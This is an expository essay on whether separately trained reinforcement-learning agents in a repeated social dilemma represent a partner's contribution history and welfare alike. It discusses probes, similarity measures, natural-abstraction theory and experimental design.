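# Do Independently Trained Agents Represent Their Partners in the Same Way?

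## Agents, social dilemmas and internal representations

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to form similar internal representations of the same inputs. When the networks are agents that play games with one another, some of the information they can usefully track is social, such as how much a partner has given in the past and how well the partner is doing. If agents that share no weights or training experience encode these quantities alike, that would be some evidence that the quantities are natural abstractions, which are summaries of the world that a wide range of learners would form because of how the world is structured. If the agents encode them differently, the form they take in any one agent may be an accident of its training run.

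### Learning agents and their hidden states

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that chooses actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to every available action. In the work described below, a neural network computes the policy, and learning changes the network's weights. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, use a common procedure called advantage actor-critic. Each agent's network outputs a policy and an estimate of the reward still to come. After a stretch of play, the algorithm compares that estimate with the reward that followed an action, and makes the action more probable if the result was better than estimated and less probable if it was worse. Later rewards count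 for less than immediate ones because a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where McKee and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99.

An agent that has to respond to the past needs a memory. A recurrent network supplies one in the form of a hidden state, a vector of internal activations that the network updates at every step. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, write the update as

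hₜ = GRU(oₜ, hₜ₋₁)

where oₜ is what the agent observes at step t and hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state from the step before. GRU stands for gated recurrent unit, a small network whose gates set how much of each old activation to keep and how much to replace. The policy depends on hₜ alone. With 128 units the hidden state is a list of 128 numbers, and whatever the agent carries over from earlier steps has to be somewhere in that list.

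### The running game

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, although all do better if all cooperate. The example used throughout is a repeated two-player game with the payoffs from *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026). In each round, both players choose at the same time to contribute (C) or withhold (D, for the game theory term "defect"). The agent's reward is listed first in each cell.

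| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays C** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Agent plays D** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the table, a contribution lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Whatever the partner does, the agent does better in a single round by withholding, because it gets 2 rather than 1 if the partner contributes and 0 rather than −1 if the partner withholds. Yet both players get 0 if they both withhold and 1 if they both contribute. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives formal conditions for a social dilemma, and the table meets them. Mutual contribution must beat mutual withholding (1 > 0), being exploited (1 > −1) and an even chance of exploiting or being exploited (1 > ½). Players must also be tempted to withhold by greed (2 > 1) or fear (0 > −1), and here both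 are present.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) restates the standard result that repetition can make mutual contribution the best course if the players do not know when the game will end and care enough about later rounds. The players must also be able to react to each other. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that a policy with no memory of earlier rounds can sustain only mutual withholding, while one bit of memory is enough for tit-for-tat, the strategy of contributing first and then copying the partner's last move.

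The agents of Weis and colleagues play 100 rounds per episode. At each step an agent observes only the outcome of the previous round (or a start signal), so it can carry information about earlier rounds only in the hidden state of its 128-unit GRU. In half of the training episodes the partner is another learner. In the other half it is a scripted partner defined by five probabilities of contributing, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent is not told who its partner is, so it can adapt only by inferring from play what sort of partner it has. Agents trained this way came to cooperate, whereas agents that received the partner's identity at the start of the episode ended in mutual withholding. These findings concern behaviour, and determining what the hidden state represents requires a separate measurement.

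Two agents can differ before either has played a round because their training runs used different seeds. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the experience that the agent samples. Its effect can be large. Weis and colleagues trained pairs of actor-critic agents against each other after the agents had learned to exploit adaptive partners. The pairs first moved towards mutual contribution, but some later collapsed into mutual withholding, depending on the seed.

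The architecture is the design of the network, including the kinds of layer, the number of units, and whether it has recurrent memory. It limits which policies the network can learn. A network without recurrence that sees only the previous round can play tit-for-tat, but it cannot tell a partner who has contributed for fifty rounds from one who has just started contributing.

### Contribution history and partner welfare

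The first social variable summarises what the partner has given. McKee and colleagues, whose agents clean a shared river so that apples will grow, let qₜ equal 1 if a player contributed at step t and 0 if not, and keep a running sum cₜ = λcₜ₋₁ + qₜ with λ = 0.97. At that setting a contribution loses half its weight in about 23 steps. A sum of this kind grows with the length of play even when the partner's conduct stays the same, so it is better to divide it by the sum that a partner who always contributed would have reached. The result is a discounted average between 0 and 1:

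Hₜ = cₜ / nₜ, where cₜ = λcₜ₋₁ + qₜ, nₜ = λnₜ₋₁ + 1, and both start at 0.

H is the partner's contribution history. Partner welfare, W, is the partner's own discounted reward, and the formula follows Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, who kept such a trace for every player in order to train agents with a distaste for unequal rewards:

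Wₜ = δWₜ₋₁ + rₜ, where rₜ is the partner's reward in round t, δ lies between 0 and 1, and W starts at 0.

One could also define welfare as the partner's expected discounted future reward. That quantity depends on how both players will act, so its correct value after the same rounds would differ between two agents with different policies. The backward-looking trace has one correct value for a given record of play, which makes it much easier to use when comparing agents.

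Both McKee and colleagues and Hughes and colleagues gave their agents the traces as inputs. The agent in the running game receives no trace and must build any equivalent from the rounds it observes, so it is worth looking for one in the hidden state.

Six rounds are enough to separate the two variables from simpler ones. To keep the arithmetic short, λ and δ are both 0.5.

| Round | Agent | Partner | Agent's reward | Partner's reward | H | W |
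|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | C | C | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 3 | D | C | 2 | −1 | 1.00 | −0.25 |
| 4 | C | D | −1 | 2 | 0.47 | 1.88 |
| 5 | C | D | −1 | 2 | 0.23 | 2.94 |
| 6 | D | C | 2 | −1 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

The partner's last action and the agent's latest reward are the same after round 3 as after round 6. However, the partner's contribution history (H) is 1.00 after round 3 and 0.62 after round 6, and its welfare (W) is −0.25 and 0.47, respectively. An agent that tracked only the last action or its own latest payoff could not distinguish these situations. When the partner stops contributing in rounds 4 and 5, H falls while W rises, so the two social variables can also be distinguished from each other. These differences appear only when play varies. If both players contributed in every round, their rewards would be identical, and no analysis could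 separate the partner's welfare from the agent's own.

These payoffs make the partner's welfare, W, hard to separate from the players' contributions. Let x = 1 if the agent contributes and y = 1 if the partner does. The partner's reward is then 2x − y, so with equal discounting W is exactly twice the discounted sum of the agent's contributions minus the discounted sum of the partner's. W could therefore be calculated from a hidden state that held only those two sums. *SODE* (2026), an evaluation of social behaviour in language models, instead uses payoffs of 3 for mutual contribution, 1 for mutual withholding, and 5 and 0 when only one player withholds. The partner's reward there is 1 + 4x − y − xy, and because the last term depends on both actions jointly, the two sums no longer determine W. A study that wanted to treat welfare as a variable in its own right would benefit from including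 such a game.

### Linear probes and decodability

A probe is a simple model trained to predict a variable from hidden states. A linear probe for contribution history has the form

Ĥ = w · h + b

where h is the hidden state, w holds one weight per unit and b is a constant. The researcher records the agent's hidden state after many different stretches of play, computes the true H for each from the record, and fits w and b on part of the data. The agent's own weights stay fixed. Decodability is the success of the probe on the part held back. For a quantity like H a usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average.

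A probe's score means little without a baseline. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that solves Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained probes on the agent's activations to predict the directions in which it would later move and push, and trained baseline probes to predict the same directions from the raw picture of the board. The probes on the activations did far better, which Bush and colleagues took as evidence that the agent itself represents the moves ahead. The matching baseline in the running game is a probe that receives only the outcome of the last round. This baseline will score above zero because a partner who has just contributed tends to have a higher H, so only the margin over it is a sign of memory.

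Another check is when information about the partner appears in the hidden states. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained GRU agents to cook with partners of varying skill and probed the hidden states for the partner's speed at each task. The probes did no better than a baseline trained on random data at the start of an episode, but improved as it went on. This is the pattern we should see if the agent can gather that information only by interacting with its partner.

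### What "alike" can mean for thirty agents

Suppose someone trains thirty agents separately on the running game and can decode H and W from every one of them. This would not show that the agents encode these variables in the same way. Each probe's weights are fitted to its own agent, so all thirty probes could succeed even if the agents used quite different codes.

To compare the agents, one gives them all the same recorded rounds and collects each agent's hidden states in a matrix. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of comparison methods, denotes this matrix R, with N rows for the situations and D columns for the units. Row 5 covers the same stretch of play in every agent's matrix, but column 5 has no common meaning across agents, and some agents may have fewer columns if the architectures differ in size.

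An invented example with two units per agent makes the difficulty plain. The rows are the situations after rounds 3, 5 and 6 above.

| After round | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 | C, unit 1 | C, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 2.94 | 2.94 | 0.23 | 3.17 | −2.71 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 1.09 | 0.15 |

Agent A stores H in unit 1 and W in unit 2. Agent B stores them in the opposite order, and agent C stores their sum in unit 1 and their difference in unit 2. Agent A contributes whenever 2 × (unit 1) − (unit 2) is positive. Agent B makes the same choices with the two weights swapped, and agent C does so with weights of 0.5 and 1.5. The weighted sums in the three situations are 2.25, −2.48 and 0.77 for all three agents. The agents hold the same information and act identically, yet the correlation between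 unit 1 of A and unit 1 of B is about −0.96.

*Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) gives the general rule that an ordinary network computes exactly the same function after the units of a layer are reordered, as long as the weights and biases leading into the layer and the weights leading out of it are reordered to match. Larger components can also be reordered. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) notes that reordering the attention heads of the language model GPT-2 need not change any of its predictions. Training doesn't favour one order over another, so there is no reason to expect runs from different seeds to arrive at the same one. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore matches the hidden units of networks from different seeds before comparing their weights.

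Mixing units, as in agent C, preserves a network's behaviour only in some cases. Klabunde and colleagues report the argument that if the next layer is linear, it can undo any invertible mixture of units, so the network's behaviour doesn't change. This holds exactly for the step from the hidden state to a linear output, but not generally for the update inside a GRU, because its gates act on each unit separately. A GRU with mixed units is therefore not generally equivalent to the original. Still, a linear output can use a variable spread over forty units as easily as one confined to a single unit.

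The natural response is to compare the relations between rows instead of matching columns, looking at which situations an agent places close together and which far apart. In the example, A and B have identical distances between situations, and C's distances are √2 times as large. Measures of representational similarity build on this idea, but comparing distances does not remove every arbitrary difference. Agent A could hold ten copies of its first unit and give each a tenth of the original output weight. Its choices would not change, but the distances between situations would depend much more on H and less on W. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) works out such cases for networks with one hidden layer. By duplicating units, rescaling them or adding units whose effects cancel, the researchers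 obtained networks that compute exactly the same function although their patterns of similarity between inputs are nearly uncorrelated. They also found networks with highly correlated patterns that compute different functions. Selecting among equivalent networks reduces this freedom, and under certain conditions choosing the one with the smallest weights leaves a single geometry. Experiments would have to show whether ordinary training brings recurrent agents near such a choice, and observing thirty agents play identically would not be enough.

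## What a natural-abstraction claim requires beyond decodability

A probe that recovers contribution history from an agent shows that one network holds that information. The natural abstraction hypothesis needs more evidence than this because it is about learners in general and the world they learn from. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, set out the hypothesis and a plan for testing it in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021).

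### Three claims in one hypothesis

Wentworth begins by observing that most details of a system make no difference to anything far away from it. A gear contains a vast number of moving atoms, yet its angle of rotation is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. When balls bounce in a box, small uncertainties about their positions grow until the positions are useless for prediction, while the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay fixed. An abstraction is a low-dimensional summary that keeps only the information that matters far away. "Far away" can refer to space or time. In the running game, time is the obvious choice, and the abstractions are whatever information from the early rounds helps predict the late ones.

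The hypothesis combines three claims. Abstractability is the claim that most physical systems have such summaries. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of learners will use approximately the same summaries. Human-compatibility is the claim that these are also the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Wentworth regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical. He considers convergence more mathematical and thinks theorems should ideally settle it, although researchers will probably need experiments to work out which theorems to look for.

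He proposes testing abstractability and human-compatibility by simulating a system in detail, computing which information survives at a distance, and checking whether that information is low-dimensional and whether people would recognise it. He proposes testing convergence by training an agent in a simulated environment with known abstractions and looking for them inside the agent. Training thirty agents on the running game is a convergence test of this kind. It could not establish abstractability, because the game's designer chose its structure, or human-compatibility, because no human takes part.

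### Natural latents

The mathematical case for expecting convergence comes from Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. They ask when Alice can be certain that her latent Λ is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be. The answer is that Λ must satisfy two conditions:

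- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent of each other given Λ.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. In the running game, suppose half of the partners contribute with probability 0.8 in every round and the other half with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. Let X₁ be the partner's moves in rounds 1 to 50 and X₂ its moves in rounds 51 to 100. Once we know the partner's type, the first fifty moves give no further information about the last fifty, so the type satisfies mediation. It also satisfies redundancy almost perfectly, because either set of fifty moves reduces our uncertainty about the type from 1 bit to less than a hundred-thousandth of a bit. If X₁ and X₂ each contained only one move, redundancy would fail, because 0.72 bits of uncertainty would remain after seeing either one.

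The theorem holds because Bob's latent also has to make X₁ and X₂ independent, so it must contain everything the two observations share. Either observation reveals Λ, so Λ is part of what they share, and Bob's latent must determine it. The conditions are also necessary. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because each trivially makes the two observations independent. Alice's latent can be a function of Bob's in both cases only if it satisfies redundancy.

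The theorem still applies when its conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias and two batches of 1,000 flips. Knowing the majority result of one batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority result of the other. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority result.

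In the example, contribution history, H, is an estimate of the natural latent, not the latent itself. With λ = 0.97, its value after round 50 is typically about 0.06 above or below the partner's true rate of contributing. This deviation depends on whether the partner happened to contribute in recent rounds, and rounds 51 to 100 provide no information about it. A study that finds H in every agent may therefore have found the partner's type instead.

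The theorem also guarantees nothing about an agent's internal code beyond the fact that a sufficiently flexible probe can decode the partner's type from it. Bob would satisfy the theorem's conditions if he merely stored a transcript of the first fifty rounds, because the partner's type is a function of the transcript, even though nothing in his memory would single it out. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, they agree more strongly, because each latent is a function of the other. But the function can be any invertible one, so the two codes need not have similar distances between situations, and a linear map may not connect them.

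Some distributions have no natural latent, even approximately. Reinforcement learning agents also may not meet the assumption that both agents make the same predictions, because they learn to collect reward and may never learn to predict events that don't affect it. Wentworth and Lorell expect many kinds of mind to converge, but they don't show that this happens. They reason that a natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for what two observations share, so systems with limited capacity should often benefit from representing it.

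### Convergence in models of a partner's behaviour

Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studies convergence using machines that predict. A transducer is a system with hidden states that takes in an action, outputs an observation with some probability, and moves to a new state. It can model a partner in the running game, with the agent's move as input and the partner's move as output.

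Many transducers can generate the same behaviour. Two states are enough to reproduce a tit-for-tat partner: one for when the agent contributed in the last round and one for when it withheld. A four-state transducer that also records the partner's own last move behaves identically, and merging the states that differ only in that record reduces it to the two-state version. If all transducers with the same behaviour reduced to a single smallest one, agents that modelled the same partner would have that smallest transducer in common.

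Whether all implementations of the same behaviour share a common core depends on the type of transducer. Unrestricted transducers need not share one, and Cifuentes shows that allowing some error in the reduction does not change this. Even simple behaviour can have several implementations with no approximate common core.

Stronger results hold for linear transducers, whose states are vectors and whose updates are linear maps. Earlier work had shown that the smallest linear transducer for a given behaviour is unique up to an invertible linear change of coordinates. Cifuentes adds that if two behaviours are close enough, a linear map carries the smallest transducer for one approximately onto the smallest transducer for the other, with an error at most proportional to the difference between the behaviours. This result applies only to behaviours that need a finite number of dimensions, and it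 does not cover transducers that are larger than necessary.

In a predictive transducer, the state contains no information about the future beyond what the observable history already provides. The smallest predictive transducer for a given behaviour is unique and merges all histories that lead to the same predictions. Two behaviours can be almost indistinguishable by ordinary measures while their smallest predictive transducers differ greatly, because the predictions after a very rare history may have nothing in common. Cifuentes recovers a convergence result by using a stricter measure that compares predictions after every possible history, however improbable. Similarly, two agents in the running game that trained mostly on steady cooperation could plausibly agree about nearly everything they normally encounter and still differ in what they expect after a partner's first betrayal.

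These theorems are about transducers, and Cifuentes assumes that trained networks contain something like transducers. Experiments have partly confirmed this for predictive transducers, but Cifuentes knows of none that has found a linear transducer inside a modern network. The results do support the prediction that if networks trained on similar data build minimal linear models, an approximately linear map should connect their representations.

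### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

A probe could recover H from one agent with an R² of 0.9 for several reasons, even if the agent has not formed an abstraction.

The simplest explanation for decodability is that the variable can be read from the inputs. If the experimenter supplies the trace as an observation, as in some of the studies described earlier, finding it in the hidden state shows only that the network has not discarded it. In the running game, where the agent sees only the previous outcome, the last-outcome baseline controls for this.

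The network might also have retained the variable without any training, which that baseline does not rule out. A recurrent network with random weights still mixes each new observation into what remains of the old ones. This produces fading sums of past inputs, and H is itself a fading sum of past contributions. With typical starting weights, a GRU unit keeps roughly half of its old activation at each step. H should therefore be fairly easy to decode from an untrained agent when λ = 0.5 and much harder when λ = 0.97, which requires a longer memory.

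Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) provide direct evidence on untrained networks in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* They generated pairs of numbers, scrambled each pair through a fixed set of 256 random cosine functions, passed the result to a small feedforward network, and probed for the original pair. Once the network had about 100 units per layer, probes recovered the numbers about as well from a network with random weights as from a trained one.

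The trained and untrained networks did differ when the researchers reversed the probe, using the two numbers to predict the network's activity. In networks with 1,024 units, this reverse R² was 0.99 after training with a penalty on large weights and 0.78 after training without it, although ordinary probes scored 1.00 on both. For untrained networks it levelled off near 0.2. The two numbers therefore accounted for nearly all the activity of a network trained with the penalty, but were only one of many things that could be decoded from a random network.

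Kutluozen and colleagues found that training gave a clearer advantage in DINOv3, a large vision model. They showed it synthetic scenes and probed for the positions of people and animals. The average R² was 0.88 for the trained model and 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. However, the untrained model's score rose to 0.66 when the researchers tuned the probe's penalty on large weights instead of fixing it. A weak control can make training look more important than it is, so a study of game-playing agents should tune the probe separately for the untrained network.

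None of these networks was recurrent, and in all of them the probed variable was present in the current input. We therefore cannot infer from these results how much of a partner's history an untrained GRU would retain, but they are reason enough to measure it. The reverse test gives a low score to a variable that a network encodes faithfully along a curve or in directions with little variance, so a low score would not show that an agent ignores its partner's history.

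Even if a probe beats both baselines, the agent's representation may be specific to one training run, and one of many that would have served equally well. Settling this requires other agents, trained separately, because no further analysis of the same agent can do it.

### A ladder of claims

Several claims of increasing strength lie between "a probe works" and "this is a natural abstraction." The table lists them for a variable such as contribution history.

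| Claim | What a researcher would need to find |
|---|---|
| Decodable in one agent | A probe beats the same probe on the latest outcome and on an untrained network |
| Decodable in all agents | The result holds for every seed and architecture in the study |
| Same geometry | The agents place the same situations close together or far apart, more than chance would produce |
| Same code up to a stated map | A map of a kind chosen in advance turns one agent's code for the variable into another's |
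| Same causal role | Altering the variable in the hidden state changes the agents' choices in the same way |
| Same under changed training conditions | The agreement survives new payoffs, partners or learning methods |
| Shared with humans | The variable matches one that people use, as measured in people |

The claims are ordered by how much each would add to the case for a natural abstraction, but a later claim can hold where an earlier one fails. In the previous section, the distances between situations were different in an agent that held ten copies of one unit than in the original agent, although a simple linear map connects their codes. A study should therefore report the result for each claim separately.

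Showing a causal role matters because similarity between agents cannot establish what they represent. Landau and Keren (2026) apply this argument in *The Concept of Representation in ML* to the Platonic representation hypothesis, the proposal that large models are converging on a shared model of reality. They draw on a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about mental content. If a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, and sometimes when they see a horse in poor light, correlation alone does not settle whether the state means "dog" or "dog, or horse in poor light". Measures of similarity between networks have the same problem because they compare patterns of correlation.

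It arises in the running game. With the two types of partner described above, H tends to be high when the partner is generous, when the partner is likely to contribute next, and when the agent can expect a good reward. Thirty agents could share a code that correlates with all three, and comparing the agents would not reveal which one the code represents. Landau and Keren argue that the answer depends on function, including what later parts of the system do with the state and how it contributes to success or failure at a task. An experimenter could shift the hidden state in the direction a probe associates with lower H and observe whether the agent starts to withhold. To separate H from expected reward, the experimenter would also need situations in which the two would lead to different choices.

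### Convergence from shared pressures

The convergent abstraction hypothesis, which dates from May 2026, offers a more modest account of agreement between learners. It holds that learners form similar abstractions when they face similar data and pressures, and that the similarity may disappear when the architecture or training objective changes. The hypothesis is modeled on an example from biology. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors but developed similar bodies because they all needed to swim fast without wasting energy. Their shared shape also depended on having a backbone, and squid, which have none, look nothing like them despite hunting in the same water.

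Image classifiers usually agree with people about ordinary photographs, but a change to the pixels that people barely notice can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. When researchers trained classifiers to give consistent answers across several image resolutions, fooling the classifiers took changes that made sense to people, such as adding spikes to an elephant to turn it into a dinosaur. This design choice extended the classifiers' agreement with human vision beyond ordinary photographs.

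Human concepts also vary with tools and tasks. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* gives the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to work out what the method referred to, and the navigators found Western maps just as puzzling, although both groups crossed the same ocean.

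Agreement across seeds among the thirty agents is therefore compatible with either hypothesis. If all of them are GRUs with 128 units that learned by the same method from the same partners and payoffs, they have been under nearly identical pressures. Evidence for the stronger hypothesis would have to come from varying those pressures. The two hypotheses differ less as the range of conditions widens, since wings evolved more than once because of the laws of aerodynamics. If agents with different memory systems, objectives and partners still encoded the partner's type in the same way, the most likely common cause would be the structure of the game. The convergent abstraction hypothesis would be the better description if the agreement held only among GRUs trained with one set of payoffs.

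### Different codes and unlearned variables

A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis can object that divergence between agents would prove little. An abstraction might be real even if each agent encodes it differently, and an agent with no use for it might never learn it.

Wentworth accepts the second point in the discussion of his proposal. A tribe living on an island near the equator will probably never encounter snow and will have no concept of it. He claims that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, with none arbitrarily close to another. A mind need not use all of them, but if it uses one, there is no ambiguity about which one it is using. This would explain how people can learn a new word from a handful of examples.

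Partner welfare may be like snow. The scripted partners of Weis and colleagues react only to the previous round, so once an agent has learned how they react, knowing their accumulated reward doesn't improve its predictions. An agent that learns only to increase its own reward has no evident reason to track W against such partners, and failing to find W in it would be little evidence about whether welfare is a natural abstraction. The agent would have a reason to track W if its partners were like the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues, whose behaviour depends on how much each player has earned. Wentworth agrees with a commenter that a variable can become natural in this way, when enough influential agents act on it.

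Contribution history could also be used to test whether the abstractions are discrete. Discounted averages with λ = 0.97 and λ = 0.96 are almost the same variable, and there are any number of others between them. If the best-fitting λ varied smoothly from seed to seed, the agents would be using a family of similar summaries with no privileged member. Another commenter distinguishes a "useful abstraction hypothesis", that good summaries exist, from a "unique abstraction hypothesis", that there is only one for each phenomenon. A smooth spread of λ would fit the first and count against the second, unless the agents all represented the same underlying variable, such as the partner's type.

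Natural latents are equivalent only up to an invertible function, so two agents can represent the same latent in different codes. But if every situation in a finite set produces a distinct hidden state in both agents, a lookup table will translate one agent's states into the other's perfectly. A researcher who allows any map will therefore always find agreement, and one who also attributes every missing variable to uselessness can never find a counterexample. To make the hypothesis testable, researchers have to choose the permitted maps and a measure of usefulness before they compare the agents. Cifuentes's result for linear transducers is a reason to start with linear maps. To measure usefulness, an experimenter could, for instance, give some agents the variable as an extra input and see whether they earn more reward than agents that receive only the ordinary observations. If agents that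 would benefit from the variable did not learn it, or learned it in codes that no permitted map connects, that would count against convergence under those conditions.

### Agents trained without language

Large language models are a convenient place to look for shared social concepts, since many already exist and they can discuss fairness and generosity at length, but agreement between them is hard to interpret. Different developers train their models on overlapping collections of human writing, in which people have already sorted behaviour into categories such as "generous" and "selfish". A model needs those categories to predict such text, whether or not the structure of social interaction would have led it to them. If two models agree, they may therefore have inherited the same human classification.

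The same problem affects agreement between language models and people. Human-compatibility is supposed to be a discovery about which abstractions people happen to use, and it loses most of its interest if the learner copied those abstractions from people. A commenter in the 2021 discussion argued that a system that has to predict English captions for images must learn to describe the images using English-language abstractions.

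Agents that start from random weights and observe only the outcomes of a game have no such source. If they encode a partner's generosity in the same way, the explanation must lie in the game, the partners, the learning method or the network's design, all of which an experimenter can vary. Human choices still enter through the design of the experiment. An observation that lists "partner contributed" as a separate input gives the agent a category it might otherwise have had to find. Agents that see the raw picture of a shared river would face a harder test than agents that receive a table of moves. The variables they learn may also fall well short of the moral concepts people associate with them. A commenter in the same discussion allows that there may be natural game-theoretic abstractions related to justice, but expects human concepts of justice to depend also on innate social instincts,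 which are products of a long evolutionary history that no agent in the running game shares.

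## Choosing which agents to train and compare

Agents trained under the same conditions may represent their partners similarly because of those conditions. A study can rule out a condition as the explanation only by varying it, so the choice of agents limits what any later measurement of similarity can show.

### What each variation tests

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a general account of agreement between separately trained models. It describes training conditions by the data distribution, sample size, model class, objective and training procedure. Agreement is reliable if two models, trained independently under stated conditions, meet a stated criterion with at least a chosen probability. On this definition, convergence is a property of training conditions, so estimating it takes many runs under each condition. Reinforcement learning complicates this because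 an agent's choices help determine the data it learns from.

In the running game, an experimenter could vary the following.

| What varies | Example | What surviving agreement would not depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Ten runs with identical settings | One set of initial weights and one sample of experience |
| Architecture | GRU, LSTM, transformer | One way of storing the past |
| Learning algorithm | Advantage actor-critic, PPO | One way of turning rewards into changes of weight |
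| Partner population | Partners that react to the last round, or to accumulated rewards | One set of habits to predict |
| Payoffs | The table used so far, or SODE's payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0 | One relation between moves and rewards |
| Objective | The agent's own reward, or a partly shared one | Pure self-interest |

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network with gates and a separate memory cell. A transformer has no recurrent state and can use the whole record of earlier rounds each time it acts. It can count a partner's past contributions on demand, whereas a GRU has to keep a running summary. Finding the same representation of contribution history in both would therefore be more impressive than finding it in two recurrent networks. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is related to advantage actor-critic but limits how much one update can change the policy.

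Sharing reward changes what the agent is trying to achieve. Let the agent's training reward be

(1 − s) × own reward + s × partner's reward

where s lies between 0 and 1. A contribution costs the agent 1 and gives the partner 2, so it changes this reward by 3s − 1. At s = 0.2 the change is −0.4, and the agent is still tempted to withhold. At s = 0.5 it is +0.5, contributing is always better, and the dilemma has disappeared. Comparing s = 0 with s = 0.2 tests the effect of the objective while keeping the game a social dilemma.

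When s is above 0, the agent has a reason to predict the partner's future rewards, because its own reward includes them. It may still have no use for the partner's accumulated welfare, W, if partners react only to the previous round. A fair test for W would therefore combine a shared reward with partners whose behaviour depends on how much they have earned.

Crossing all the options (three architectures and two settings of each of the other four factors) gives 48 combinations, or 480 training runs at ten seeds each. A smaller design starts with thirty agents, ten in each architecture, and then changes one of the other factors at a time. It takes 150 runs but could miss an effect that appears only when two factors change together.

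### Agents trained apart and agents trained together

Two agents that learn by playing each other can settle on a private convention, a way of coordinating that works only between them. Researchers who study zero-shot coordination, the ability to cooperate with a stranger without practice, detect such conventions through cross-play, in which they train several pairs separately and then swap partners between pairs.

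*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players score only if they pull the same one of ten levers. Nine levers give 1 point and the tenth gives 0.9. A pair that trains together will learn to pull one of the nine. If each pair's choice among them is arbitrary, players from different pairs match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever. The paper reports the same pattern in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Agents that had trained with copies of themselves scored about 24 with those copies and less than 3 on average with agents from other training runs.

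Conventions can form in a social dilemma too. One pair might learn to withhold in round 1 as a handshake, then contribute in later rounds only if the partner also withheld in round 1. Another pair might contribute from the start, but stop for good if a partner withholds. Over 100 rounds, each member of the first pair earns 99 and each member of the second earns 100. If we put one agent from each pair together, the handshake agent earns 2 in round 1 and the other loses 1. Both then withhold in every later round, and neither earns anything more.

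In this example, one agent treats a partner who withholds in round 1 as a friend, and the other treats it as a traitor. Their hidden states after that round could therefore differ for reasons unrelated to whether generosity is a natural abstraction. Conversely, two agents trained together have adapted to each other and could be similar because of that shared history, so comparing them would not test whether independent learners converge.

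Training every agent separately against the same scripted partners avoids both problems. Scripted partners do not adapt, so they cannot help invent a convention. If agents also face other learners, as those of Weis and colleagues do in half of their episodes, the comparison should include only one agent from each training run.

Cross-play is a useful check in either case, although good scores do not establish that agents have similar representations. Agents A, B and C in the earlier example made identical choices with different codes, so all three would score equally well with any given partner. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) offers some evidence of a link in practice. In its regression, models with more similar representations reached more cooperative outcomes. This correlation does not show whether similarity helps models cooperate or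 both have a common cause.

### How separately trained networks differ

Most of what we know about variation between runs comes from studies of recurrent networks trained on tasks from neuroscience. These networks learn from correct answers instead of rewards and have no partners, but like the agents in the running game, they must carry information forward in a hidden state.

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks for each of three tasks. The networks covered 96 combinations of four architectures (including GRUs and LSTMs), two activation functions, three network sizes and four strengths of penalty on large weights, with 30 seeds per combination. To compare the geometry of hidden states, they used SVCCA, which discards directions in which a network's activity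 hardly varies and then finds the linear combinations of units that correlate best between two networks. The networks clustered by architecture and activation function, even though all had learned their tasks well. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), another similarity score, gave similar results.

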